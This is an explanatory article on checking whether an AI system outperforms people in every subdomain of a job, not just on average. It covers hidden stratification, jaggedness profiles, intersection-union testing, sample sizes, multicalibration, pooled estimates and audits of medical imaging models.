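# Checking that an AI system is better than people in every part of a job, not only on average

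## How a good average can hide a weak part

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can do a job better than people on average and still do part of it worse. A program that reads chest X-rays might make fewer mistakes than radiologists over a year of films, but more mistakes on films of small children. A driverless car might crash less often per mile than human drivers, but still handle roadworks badly. The overall figures favour the machine in both cases, so anyone deciding whether to give it the job also needs to compare it with people on each part of the work.

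The *domain* is the whole task being considered for automation, such as reading chest X-rays or driving in a city. A *subdomain* is a part of the domain, named in advance, that someone can decide separately whether to automate, such as X-rays of children or driving in heavy rain. A *partition* divides the domain into subdomains that together cover all of it. A *slice* is any subset of cases that an analyst picks out, whether or not it was named in advance. The *human baseline* is the measured performance, on the same kind of case, of the people the AI system is compared with.

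*Subdomain superiority* means that a system does better than the human baseline in every subdomain. *Non-inferiority* is the weaker claim that the system is not worse than the baseline by more than a stated margin, such as two percentage points.

### Measuring performance

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of cases judged correctly. It can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose that 100 X-rays out of 10,000 show a tumour. A program that clears every X-ray is 99% accurate but finds no tumours. Medical researchers therefore also report *sensitivity*, the share of true cases that the test catches (here 0%), and *specificity*, the share of non-cases that it correctly clears (here 100%).

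Many programs give each case a score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which a case counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. The *AUC* ("area under the curve") summarises performance across all thresholds. As *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores above a randomly chosen non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

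All these figures can conceal a weak part, and for accuracy the reason is plain arithmetic. If a domain has n subdomains, then

overall accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

where each w is a subdomain's share of the cases and each a is the accuracy within it. A change in one subdomain moves the total only in proportion to its share. If a subdomain holds 4% of the cases, accuracy there has to fall by 25 percentage points to take a single point off the total.

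Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, note that when language models simulate survey respondents, the largest groups dominate any figure computed over the full sample. A simulated survey can even match the population's mean while being wrong about every group in it, if the errors cancel. Errors on a yes-or-no task cannot cancel in this way, but a system's small lead over people on common cases can offset a large deficit on rare ones.

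Training can help create the weak part as well as hide it, because developers usually train a model to minimise its average error, and a small group contributes little to that average. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, call the result "representation disparity", meaning low error overall but high error in a group that makes up a small share of the population. Their main example is speech recognition, which was accurate in general but much less accurate for minority accents. They also describe a feedback effect in which people who get poor results stop using the product, so their group supplies even less data for the next round of training.

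Often nobody has labelled the group on which a system does badly. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use *hidden stratification* to mean that a labelled class contains unlabelled subgroups on which performance differs. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers solid and subsolid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edge. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that larger subgroups can dominate accuracy, sensitivity and AUC, so a good result on a fresh test set may be falsely reassuring. A *slice discovery method* is an algorithm that searches for such subgroups by looking for coherent sets of cases on which a model does badly.

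### A worked example

Suppose an AI gets 95% of 10,000 cases right and people get 92% right. On one group of 400 of those cases, or 4% of the total, the AI gets 70% right and people get 90% right.

| | Cases | AI errors | People's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the slice | 400 | 120 | 40 |
| Everywhere else | 9,600 | 380 | 760 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 800 |
| Total, if slice errors cost ten times as much | | 1,580 | 1,160 |

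The AI makes far fewer errors than people in total, even though it makes three times as many inside the slice. It could get all 400 cases in the slice wrong and still make fewer errors overall, 780 compared with 800 for people.

The plain count gives every error the same weight. Errors are rarely equally bad in medicine, where, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues observe, serious diseases tend to be less common than mild ones. If an error in the slice counts ten times as much as an error elsewhere, the AI's total becomes 380 + 1,200 = 1,580 and the people's becomes 760 + 400 = 1,160, so the AI now does worse. The totals are equal when a slice error counts 4.75 times as much as an ordinary one, which doesn't seem a high ratio if the slice contains the dangerous cases.

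This is why accuracy, or even AUC, cannot show whether an AI system is better unless we also consider how much harm its errors do. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guide to 32 measures, separates purely statistical measures from those that properly account for the harm done by misclassification. It recommends reporting at least one of the second kind alongside the AUC, such as "net benefit", which weighs the benefit of the cases caught against the harm of false alarms.

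The reversal also has a general form, which Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, derives in an economic model of uneven AI. Suppose that system H has a lower average error, m, than system L, but has enough bad failures that the average of its squared error, v, is higher. Suppose too that large errors do disproportionate harm. Then there is a single cutoff at which the better choice changes:

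q* = φ(v_H − v_L) / (m_L − m_H)

A higher q means that errors do less harm, and φ is the extra weight that large errors carry. Users do better with H when q is above the cutoff. Below it, errors do more harm and users do better with L, even though L has a worse average. Gans is comparing two competing AI products, but the algebra also works if L is a team of people.

In the example, a third option is for people to keep the 400 slice cases and the AI to take the other 9,600. Total errors then fall to 420, fewer than either would make alone, and the cost-weighted total falls to 780. A *hand-off rule* decides whether the system or a person handles each case. This one depends on a person or a system recognising the slice cases as they arrive.

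All these totals also depend on the mix of cases. If the same AI and the same people worked at a specialist hospital where the slice makes up 20% of cases, the AI's accuracy would drop to 90.8%, while the people's would barely change, at 91.7%. The AI would then be less accurate overall than the people, although neither had got better or worse at any type of case. The people overtake the AI when the slice reaches about 17% of cases.

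For this reason Gans recommends scoring a system with *deployment weights*, the share of each kind of case in actual use, estimated from usage logs where those exist. Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) often weight every topic equally instead. Gans illustrates the danger with a bridge that alternates between safe 2-metre spans and sagging 8-metre ones. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres, but a person walking across spends 80% of the way on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the crossing on the longer kind. Similarly, in the model, a larger and better-trained system becomes more reliable overall, but its reliability stays just as uneven.

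The bridge relies on the assumption that the weak regions make up a larger share of the real work than of the test. But many of the slices that worry doctors are a small share of both, and there the average misleads simply because those slices barely affect it.

### Jagged profiles

People are also better at some tasks than others, and employers have long experience of working around that. A radiologist who reads difficult films well can usually be trusted with easy ones. It is unsafe to assume the same of AI. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that AI often makes errors no human would make, even when its overall error rate is as good as an expert's. A *jagged profile* is a pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks that differs markedly from the human pattern. The image became popular after researchers described a "jagged technological frontier" in a 2023 experiment with management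 consultants.

Recent systems still show this pattern. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven leading AI systems on 32 unusual cases from real patients. All seven failed the same 11 cases, often in the same way. On one hip X-ray, for example, every system missed the same second fracture. No system expressed doubt, asked for better images or declined to answer on any case it failed. Because the cases were unusual, the failure rate does not show how often these systems would fail in everyday practice. But the shared failures suggest that asking a second AI to check the first would have caught fewer errors than one might hope.

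Much simpler systems show the same pattern. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, trained small networks to predict the next board in an artificial game whose correct probabilities are known exactly and depend on a hidden mode set by earlier boards. Averaged over ordinary play, the networks' error was less than a thirtieth of the pass mark. But on certain specially constructed sequences, their probabilities were off by about 0.25, as much as if they had the mode reversed.

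Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, propose a way to put numbers on all this. For each task they compute

z = (model's score − human mean) / human standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around their mean, so a z of +1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the average person. Each z is then clipped at a limit, such as 3 in either direction, to keep one vastly superhuman result from dominating the rest. The clipped scores make up the model's jaggedness profile. The *jaggedness index*, J, is the standard deviation of those scores, which is the square root of their average squared distance from the model's own mean.

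The worked example has two tasks. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the human mean was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so z = (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the human mean was 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model scored 41%, so z = −1.02. The second row shows the same calculation for Gemini 2.5 Pro's successor.

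| | Mathematics (z) | Visual reasoning (z) | Mean z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Neither row describes what AI can do now, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to illustrate the method. They are a good illustration, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean of 0.49 places it well above the human average, even though its visual reasoning would have put it in roughly the bottom 16% of people. The mathematics baseline, unlike the puzzle baseline, consists of strong competitors. The mathematics score, and therefore J, would presumably have been higher against ordinary adults, so the index depends on which people the evaluator chooses.

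J is a reasonable summary of how uneven a model is, but it cannot justify deploying one. Morris and colleagues point out that a system can be worse than people and still have a J of zero, as long as it is equally worse everywhere. For example, a system exactly one standard deviation below people on every task scores −1 throughout, so its scores have no spread and J = 0. A system can also do better than people and have a high J, as Gemini 3 Pro did when it beat the human mean on both tasks with a J of 0.91. Subdomain superiority depends on the lowest score in the profile, which J does not measure. Even that score is an average over everything in its task, so a weak part of "visual reasoning" can go unnoticed, just as the 400 cases did.

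Whether jaggedness will last is an open question. Morris and colleagues expect it to, but they allow that it may be a feature of the present stage only, and that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself to overcome its relative weaknesses. The fall in J from 1.50 to 0.91 is consistent with that possibility, though two tasks are very little evidence. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern. In that study, 30 versions of language models were asked for as many distinct ideas as possible on each of 155 scientific questions, and the stronger models varied more from question to question, giving many ideas on some and very few on others. However, the score has no upper limit, so any rise in the average would widen the spread somewhat, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. An organisation with a job to hand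 over can find out whether the weak parts are fading by testing each part, without waiting for the wider question to be settled.

### Ways of dividing up ability

Testing each part requires a list of parts, and Morris and colleagues describe three ways to draw one up.

The list can follow *cognitive abilities*, such as memory and reasoning. It usually has only ten to twenty headings and rests on long research into human psychology, so it is useful for tracking general progress and for summarising a model on a single page. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a version with ten faculties, from perception and attention to social cognition. They would give each system a percentile relative to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. That baseline is sensible for measuring general intelligence, but a hospital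 needs to compare a system with its own radiologists. It is also hard to know what a dip in "attention" would mean for reading X-rays. Burnell and colleagues state that such tests do not replace evaluating a system in the workflow where it will be used.

*Practical skills*, such as writing or coding, are easier for a user or a product team to interpret, and many benchmarks already measure them. But a full list is very long (one European catalogue has about 14,000 skills), and any shortlist could be criticized as arbitrary. Skills also change as jobs change.

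A list of *deployed uses* starts from what people already do with AI systems. It suits policymakers who want to know about economic effects, and it can supply the deployment weights that Gans asks for. But it is always somewhat out of date, because there are no records of a use until somebody has tried it.

For a single job, it is practical to combine the last two approaches by starting with the cases that actually arrive and dividing them by what makes them difficult or dangerous. Kutzner and colleagues advise choosing groups based on the decision at hand, fixing them before looking at any results, and reporting the worst group's figure beside the average. In their example about electricity prices for electric cars, they expect the most informative division to be whether a household has its own charging point, ahead of ordinary demographics. For a program that looks for collapsed lungs on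 chest X-rays, the equivalent might be whether the patient has already been treated with a chest drain, because Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that one such model did far worse on patients who did not yet have one.

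## What statistical theory requires of the claim

Every accuracy figure comes from a sample of cases, so an AI system can look better than people in a subdomain by luck. Anyone who claims that the system is better in every subdomain has to rule out luck in each one, including the rare ones. That takes far more evidence than showing that the system is better on average.

### One hypothesis for each subdomain

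A statistical test begins with a *null hypothesis*, the claim that the tester hopes to reject. Let aᵢ be the AI's true accuracy in subdomain i, and let hᵢ be the people's. The null hypotheses are

superiority: aᵢ ≤ hᵢ

non-inferiority: aᵢ ≤ hᵢ − δ

where δ is the margin. With a margin of five percentage points, the tester tries to reject the claim that the AI is at least five points worse than people.

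A system that falls short of the standard may still pass by luck, and testers usually limit the probability of such a false pass to 5% or 2.5%. A system that meets the standard may also fail by chance, and the probability that it passes is called the test's *power*. A failed test therefore does not show that the AI is worse than people, because the sample may have been too small.

Subdomain superiority is false if the AI is no better than people in even one subdomain. The null hypothesis for the whole claim is therefore the union of the null hypotheses for each subdomain: the AI is no better in subdomain 1, or no better in subdomain 2, and so on. *Intersection-Union Tests* (Berger, 2016) recommends a simple method for hypotheses of this form, the *intersection-union test*, which passes only if every separate test passes.

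Researchers who run many tests normally have to make each one stricter, but they need not do so when the AI must pass every test. If the AI is worse than people at reading X-rays of children, it can earn the overall claim only if the test on children gives a false pass. The chance of that is at most 5%, however many other tests there are. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) applies the same reasoning. For instance, a combination vaccine typically has to succeed against each of the germs it targets, so its makers need no correction for testing several.

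Requiring success on every test reduces statistical power. If a drug has an 80% chance of passing each of two independent tests, it has only a 64% chance of passing both. With ten independent tests at 90% power each, a system that is better than people on all ten will pass them all only 35% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing all ten, it needs about 99% power on each. Some statisticians have suggested compensating with a looser threshold for each test, such as 6% or 7% instead of 5%. The FDA rejects this and advises careful thought before requiring success on more than two measures.

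These multiplications assume that the tests are independent. Tests of different subdomains nearly are, because they use different cases, whereas two symptoms in the same patient are often related. The main exception is when the same few people supply the human baseline for every subdomain, since an unusually weak group would make the AI look good in all of them.

The all-or-nothing test also gives developers a reason to list fewer subdomains, or to merge a weak part of the work with a strong one. An alternative is to let the AI take over whichever subdomains it passes, but then the chance of a false pass grows with the number of subdomains tested. If the AI is no better than people in any of ten subdomains, it has a 40% chance of at least one false pass at the 5% level. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni method, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the AI would have to pass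 each of the ten at the 0.5% level.

A decision-maker may also want to know how much better the AI is in each subdomain. *Simultaneous inference of correlated marginal tests using intersection-union or union-intersection test principle* (2021) compares the intersection-union test with an alternative that gives confidence intervals valid for all the comparisons together. The alternative has less power, but the loss seems acceptable because the intervals are easy to interpret.

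### Searching for any failure

An auditor may instead look through many slices for any in which the AI does worse than people. Each added test makes a false alarm more likely, because it is another chance to find a failure that isn't there. In a podcast about its guidance, the FDA compares this to the weather. If the chance of rain is 10% today and 10% tomorrow, the chance of rain on at least one day is close to 20%. At a 2.5% error rate per test, the chance of at least one false finding is about 7% for three independent tests and 22% for ten. An auditor who checks 100 slices at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms even if the AI is exactly as good as people in all of them.

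A Bonferroni correction would remove most of these false alarms, but it would also make real failures harder to detect. In a safety audit, a false alarm only leads to a second check, so it makes sense to flag slices even on weak evidence and then retest them on fresh cases. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence for the AI if most of the slices were small. To establish subdomain superiority, the tests must show that the AI is better in each slice, and a search that finds nothing shows only that no test detected a failure.

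### How many cases each subdomain needs

When the AI and people judge separate sets of cases, the number of cases each side needs is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [a(1 − a) + h(1 − h)] / d²

Here z₁ depends on the permitted rate of false passes (1.645 for 5%) and z₂ on the power (1.282 for 90%). The expression in square brackets measures the chance variation in the two scores, and d is the distance between the true difference and the edge of the null hypothesis.

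If both sides are really 90% accurate and the margin is five points, then n = 2.927² × 0.18 / 0.0025, or about 617 cases per side. The table shows how this number changes. Every row uses the same 5% error rate, and all but the last use 90% power in each subdomain.

| True accuracy, AI and people | What the AI must show | Cases per side |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | Not worse by 5 points | 617 |
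| 92% and 90% | Not worse by 5 points | 286 |
| 90% and 90% | Not worse by 2.5 points | 2,467 |
| 95% and 92% | Better | 1,153 |
| 90% and 90%, in each of ten subdomains | Not worse by 5 points in any, with 90% power overall | 1,126 in each |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases needed. A modest study can detect a large deficit in a subdomain, but ruling out a small deficit takes a much larger study. In the earlier worked example, where the AI got 70% of the slice right and people got 90%, about 65 cases per side would be enough to detect the gap with 90% power.

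If a rare subdomain makes up 4% of the flow, a hospital that takes cases as they arrive has to collect about 15,400 per side to obtain 617. It can instead oversample by picking rare cases from an archive until it has enough. Experts then need to establish the right answer for 617 cases instead of 15,400. Oversampling works only if the archive records which cases belong to the subdomain, and analysts must apply deployment weights to the results before they calculate any overall figure.

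A second saving comes from having both sides judge the same cases, such as the same X-rays. The comparison then depends on the cases where one side is right and the other is wrong. If both are 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated, this happens in 18% of cases, and the study needs 617 cases in total instead of 617 for each side. If half of the AI's errors fall on cases that people also get wrong, the share drops to 10% and 343 cases are enough. If their errors never coincide, the study needs 686. Sharing cases therefore saves less when the AI's abilities are uneven and it makes mistakes that people would not. It is also impossible in some domains, such as driving, because a computer and a person cannot both drive the same car through the same traffic.

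All these figures hold only if each case is independent of the others. Ten X-rays of one patient provide less evidence than one X-ray from each of ten patients, and a thousand judgements by two radiologists are weak evidence of how other radiologists would perform.

### When there are no failures at all

For rare and serious errors, a test may end without a single failure. The failure rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

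p = 3 / n

By the *rule of three*, a tester who sees no failures in 300 cases can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The limit is 1.2% for 250 cases, which is a threshold in a Utah pilot described in a later section.

That may be reassuring or useless, depending on the human baseline. If people make a particular fatal mistake once in 10,000 cases, the AI needs about 30,000 cases without one before the limit falls to the human rate. If those cases belong to a subdomain that makes up 4% of the work, the test needs about 750,000 cases in all. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the test then needs over 50% more cases.

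### Why no partition is final

Even a system that passes in every subdomain may be weak in some part of one. Twenty yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the patient is a child or whether the scanner is portable, give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. A test set of 10,000 cases leaves at least 99% of these combinations untested. Testing each combination with 617 cases per side would take about 647 million cases per side.

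Testing one attribute at a time is feasible but can miss large gaps between combinations of attributes. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population divided evenly and independently by race and gender, and a program that approves only black men and white women. It approves half of each race and half of each gender, so checking race or gender alone reveals no disparity, yet it rejects every black woman. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes milder versions in practice, citing research in which common methods for making programs fair often equalised results on each attribute separately but left substantial gaps between combinations.

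Nor can an auditor demand good results in every conceivable subset. As Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect program does badly on the set of cases it got wrong. The auditor needs a family of groups that people can describe without knowing the results, such as all combinations of recorded attributes. The requirement is then that, for every group in the family,

(group's share of the population) × (gap between its rate and the overall rate) ≤ γ

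where γ is a small tolerance. Kearns and colleagues apply this to approval rates and, with the share counted over true negatives only, to false-positive rates. The same arithmetic works for errors. In the worked example the slice held 4% of cases, and the AI's error rate there was 30%, compared with 5% overall, so the product is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01. An auditor with a tolerance of 0.02 would clear that system. A group of one case in a thousand would satisfy a tolerance of 0.001 even if the AI got every case in it wrong. Some allowance for small groups is unavoidable, because their rates are so uncertain, but it means that passing such an audit offers little protection to rare cases.

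Computation is a bigger obstacle than the amount of data. Each case belongs to many groups at once, so the data needed to estimate these size-weighted quantities for 2ᵈ groups grows only in proportion to d, the number of attributes. But Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a badly treated group is equivalent to *weak agnostic learning*, which means finding a rule that predicts labels somewhat better than chance when there may be no rule that fits them perfectly. The two problems are linked because, if a program behaves differently in some group, membership of that group helps to predict what the program will do. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method solves this learning problem in every case, even for simple families such as combinations of yes-or-no attributes.

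This is a worst-case result, and ordinary learning methods often succeed on real data. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search for mistreated groups in a dataset on communities and crime, defining groups by weighted combinations of 18 attributes. To train a classifier, they had an "auditor" repeatedly find the group with the worst violation and a "learner" adjust to it. The resulting classifiers had approximately equal false-positive rates across the groups that the auditor could find, and they still made useful predictions. Slice discovery methods are similar practical searches. Anyone can check a bad group found by such a search on new cases, but a bad group may still exist if the search finds none.

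### Multicalibration

Another approach is to build the guarantee into the AI's predictions. A program is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, among patients to whom it gives a 70% chance of disease, about 70% have it. But a program that gives every member of a group the group's average risk is also perfectly calibrated for that group, even though it cannot tell the sick members from the healthy ones.

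*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposes *multicalibration*, which requires approximate calibration in every group of a chosen family. The groups may overlap and need not correspond to legally protected categories. The training method starts with any set of predictions and looks for a group and a score level where the predictions are off by more than a tolerance, α. It shifts those predictions towards the observed rate and repeats until it finds no more violations. Because each search depends on earlier corrections, the method could fit accidents of the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this risk with a technique borrowed from data privacy.

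The number of training cases their method needs is at most proportional to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × s^1.5)

where s is the smallest share of the population that a protected group may have. The logarithm makes large families affordable. Going from a million groups to a billion multiplies the requirement by only 1.5. Small groups are much more expensive: lowering the minimum share from 4% to 0.1% multiplies it by about 250. The computing time can also grow with the number of groups, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that avoiding this is, in general, as hard as the learning problem in Kearns and colleagues' result.

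Later researchers have reduced how quickly the required number of cases grows as the permitted error shrinks. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, for a standard measure of average calibration error, the minimum number of cases for multicalibration grows roughly as the inverse cube of the permitted error, compared with the inverse square for ordinary calibration. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about eight times as many cases instead of four. The inverse cube applies when the family of groups may grow as the permitted error shrinks. For a fixed list of groups, the inverse square is enough, which is another advantage of naming subdomains in advance.

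Multicalibration barely reduces overall accuracy, and it would make an AI's stated confidence more useful to a hand-off rule. But it does not show that the AI is better than people. Suppose 10% of the patients in some group have a tumour, and nothing in the AI's data separates them from the rest. An AI that predicts 10% for every patient in the group is then calibrated, while a radiologist who notices something the AI cannot use may find most of the tumours.

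### Borrowing strength across small subdomains

Some subdomains will always have too few cases for a useful test of their own. Statisticians often handle them with a *hierarchical model*, which treats the subdomains as related and pulls each noisy result towards the overall average. In a simple version,

estimate = k × (subdomain's own result) + (1 − k) × (overall average)

k = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ is the typical true difference between subdomains and s is the typical error from sampling. A large subdomain has a small s, so its estimate stays close to its own data. A small one moves most of the way to the average.

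If an AI's true accuracy is 90% in each of 20 subdomains, and each is tested with 100 cases, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 84% by chance. Someone who reads only the raw figures would wrongly conclude that the AI has a weak spot. A hierarchical model corrects for this by pulling the low figure back towards 90%.

The same pull can hide a real weakness. Suppose the AI averages 95%, subdomains typically differ from that average by two points, and the AI gets only 14 of 20 cases right in one of them. The sampling error for 20 cases is about 4.9 points, so k is 0.14 and the pooled estimate is 91.4%. If people are 90% accurate there, the AI appears to beat them despite scoring 70%. A system with a true accuracy of 95% would do that badly on 20 cases only about once in 3,000 tries. With 400 cases and the same 70%, the estimate would be about 76%, well below people's 90%.

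The model goes wrong here because it relies on the assumption that the subdomain resembles the others. That assumption is often reasonable for hospitals or schools, but it is in doubt when an AI's performance varies sharply between subdomains. A model that allows for occasional extreme subdomains would pull the estimate less toward the others. Pooled estimates are useful for deciding where to collect more data, but they are poor grounds for giving the AI a subdomain that has hardly any data of its own. Reports should give the raw counts beside the pooled estimates.

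### Reading differences between subgroups

A lower score in one subgroup does not necessarily mean that the AI handles that subgroup badly. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across subgroups that differ in how common the disease is or in their mix of patients.

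This happened at the specialist hospital in the worked example, where the AI was less accurate only because more of the patients were hard cases for it. In such situations, Pfohl and colleagues suggest supplementing the ordinary comparison with one that reweights the cases so that the subgroups have a similar mix.

A difference in how often the outcome occurs has a similar effect. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine forecasts of an 80% chance of rain every day in one city and 20% in another. It rains on eight days out of ten in the first city and two out of ten in the second, so the forecasts were as good as they could be. But if every forecast above 50% is treated as a prediction of rain, every dry day in the first city is a false alarm, while the second city has no false alarms.

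Subdomain superiority avoids part of this difficulty because it compares the AI with people inside each subdomain, and hard cases are often hard for both. This no longer helps if the AI and the people see different mixes of cases. For example, an AI tested on archived X-rays from a teaching hospital may not be comparable with radiologists whose results come from routine screening.

Selection is a more serious problem because adding more cases from the same source does not fix it. For example, an archive that keeps only X-rays followed by a biopsy leaves out most of the tumours that doctors missed, because doctors order biopsies when they see something suspicious. Pfohl and colleagues show that when selection depends both on the outcome and on the patient's features or subgroup, even a model that is optimal for the archive may be miscalibrated in the wider population. Analysts therefore have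 to state how cases entered the data and what they assume about those that did not. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, similarly urge evaluators to document their design choices, because some of those choices affect the results.

### What it costs not to know where a system is weak

Statistical tests of each subdomain are expensive, so whether to run them depends partly on how much the results help users. Gans examines this benefit using a model in which people know an AI's average quality but not its reliability on the task in front of them.

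Tasks lie along a line, and similar tasks are close together. The correct answer drifts randomly from one task to the next, following the process that mathematicians call Brownian motion. The AI knows the answers at randomly scattered points, with an average of λ points per unit of length, and makes the best possible estimate in between. In a gap of length X, at a distance t from one end, its expected squared error is

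t(X − t) / X

The error is zero at the known points and greatest in the middle. Averaged over the gap, it is X/6.

The average gap has length 1/λ, which suggests an average error of 1/(6λ). But the inspection paradox applies here as it did on the bridge, and the gap around a randomly chosen task has an average length of 2/λ. The error that users experience is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the first figure. Using the AI on a task is worth 1 minus the squared error divided by q, where a higher q again means that errors do less harm. Not using it is worth 0. A user who cannot see the gaps should adopt the AI only if

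q ≥ 1/(3λ)

An organisation that tests one item per gap, however long the gap, will think that half this value of q is enough. If q is between half this value and the full value, managers adopt a system that makes their workers worse off on average, even though managers and workers both read their own evidence correctly.

Users who can see the AI's local reliability do much better, because they can use it only where its error is below q. At the threshold, where blind use is worth nothing on average, Gans's formulas imply that informed users would give the AI about 62% of tasks and gain about a third of the value of error-free answers to every task. Local knowledge also adds most at this threshold, because informed users would delegate few tasks to a much worse system and nearly all tasks to a much better one. Gans concludes that human review is most valuable when a system is almost good enough.

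Users can learn the map by checking the AI's answers, and Gans derives a limit on how quickly their uncertainty must fall if they always check where they are least sure. In the model, users learn quickly in a narrow workflow with stable templates and slowly in open-ended work. Cautious users face an "abstention trap", in which they stop giving the AI tasks it once did badly and so never discover that a new version does them well. An organisation that keeps some subdomains for people should therefore retest the AI in those subdomains after each major update.

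Gans offers no data. His model assumes that the alternative to the AI is worth the same on every task, but people, like the AI, do worse on hard cases, so handing those cases back to them may gain less than the model implies. The part about learning also assumes that updates never make the AI worse at anything. Real updates can, so the subdomains that the AI has already passed need retesting too.

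## Audits of labelled cases

To find where an AI system is weak, an auditor can take cases with known answers, sort them into groups and measure performance in each group. The sorting is the difficult part. A hospital archive records which X-rays show a hip fracture but rarely which of those fractures were faint, so someone has to add that label. Much of the evidence on hidden weaknesses in medical AI exists because radiologists added labels like this.

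Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, whose paper made hidden stratification a concern in medical imaging, describe three methods.

In *schema completion*, an expert lists the important subgroups in advance and labels the test cases accordingly. A professional body could agree on such a list and make it a standard. But the list protects only against failures its author thought of, the labelling is slow, and new treatments can make the list outdated.

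In *error auditing*, the expert looks through the model's mistakes for anything they have in common. This can reveal a group that nobody thought to list, and only the suspicious groups need new labels. The method depends on the expert noticing the pattern, which is hard if the group is so rare that it accounts for only two or three of the mistakes.

Slice discovery, also called *algorithmic measurement*, uses a program to sort cases into groups. This saves labour, but the program can separate only groups that look different in the data it analyses, and a person still has to inspect the results.

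### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the clearest failure by auditing the errors of a model built from a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothoraxes) it had missed were in patients without a chest drain, which doctors commonly insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the test cases by whether they showed a drain.

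The table gives the results. Its last column comes from the version of the paper published in 2020, which Oakden-Rayner (2021) reprints in the doctoral thesis *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Sensitivity when specificity is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 94% |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 99% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 85% |

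A chest drain is a good clue to a pneumothorax in archived cases, where 80% of the test patients with the condition had one. But a doctor inserts the drain after finding the pneumothorax, to treat it. The model did worst on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, whereas a treated one poses little danger.

The three AUCs are slightly inconsistent. If both groups were ranked against the same X-rays, an 80:20 mix would give an overall AUC of about 0.91. The gap between the groups is still large. No radiologists read the same X-rays for comparison, which is a bigger limitation. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that radiologists also commonly miss small untreated pneumothoraces, so the audit showed where the model was weak but not that people would have done better there.

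### Four causes of a weak group

The chest drain is an example of a *spurious cue*, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't part of the disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues identify three other reasons a system may do poorly on a group of cases: the group is rare, its labels are poor, or its distinguishing features are subtle.

Both rare and subtle fractures appeared in the audit of a model that detects hip fractures. A radiologist completed the schema for 643 fractures, recording where each one was and how far the bone had moved.

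| Type of fracture | Cases | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 98.1% |
| Subtle | 38 | 90.0% |
| Cervical (through the neck of the thigh bone) | 81 | 91.1% |
| Subcapital (just below the ball of the joint) | 169 | 98.7% |
| Severely displaced | 228 | 99.6% |

Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but about 7 of the roughly 12 fractures the model missed. The published version adds that the AUCs for subtle and cervical fractures did not differ significantly from the overall AUC, although the sensitivities at the working threshold did. An auditor who compared only AUCs could have concluded there was no problem.

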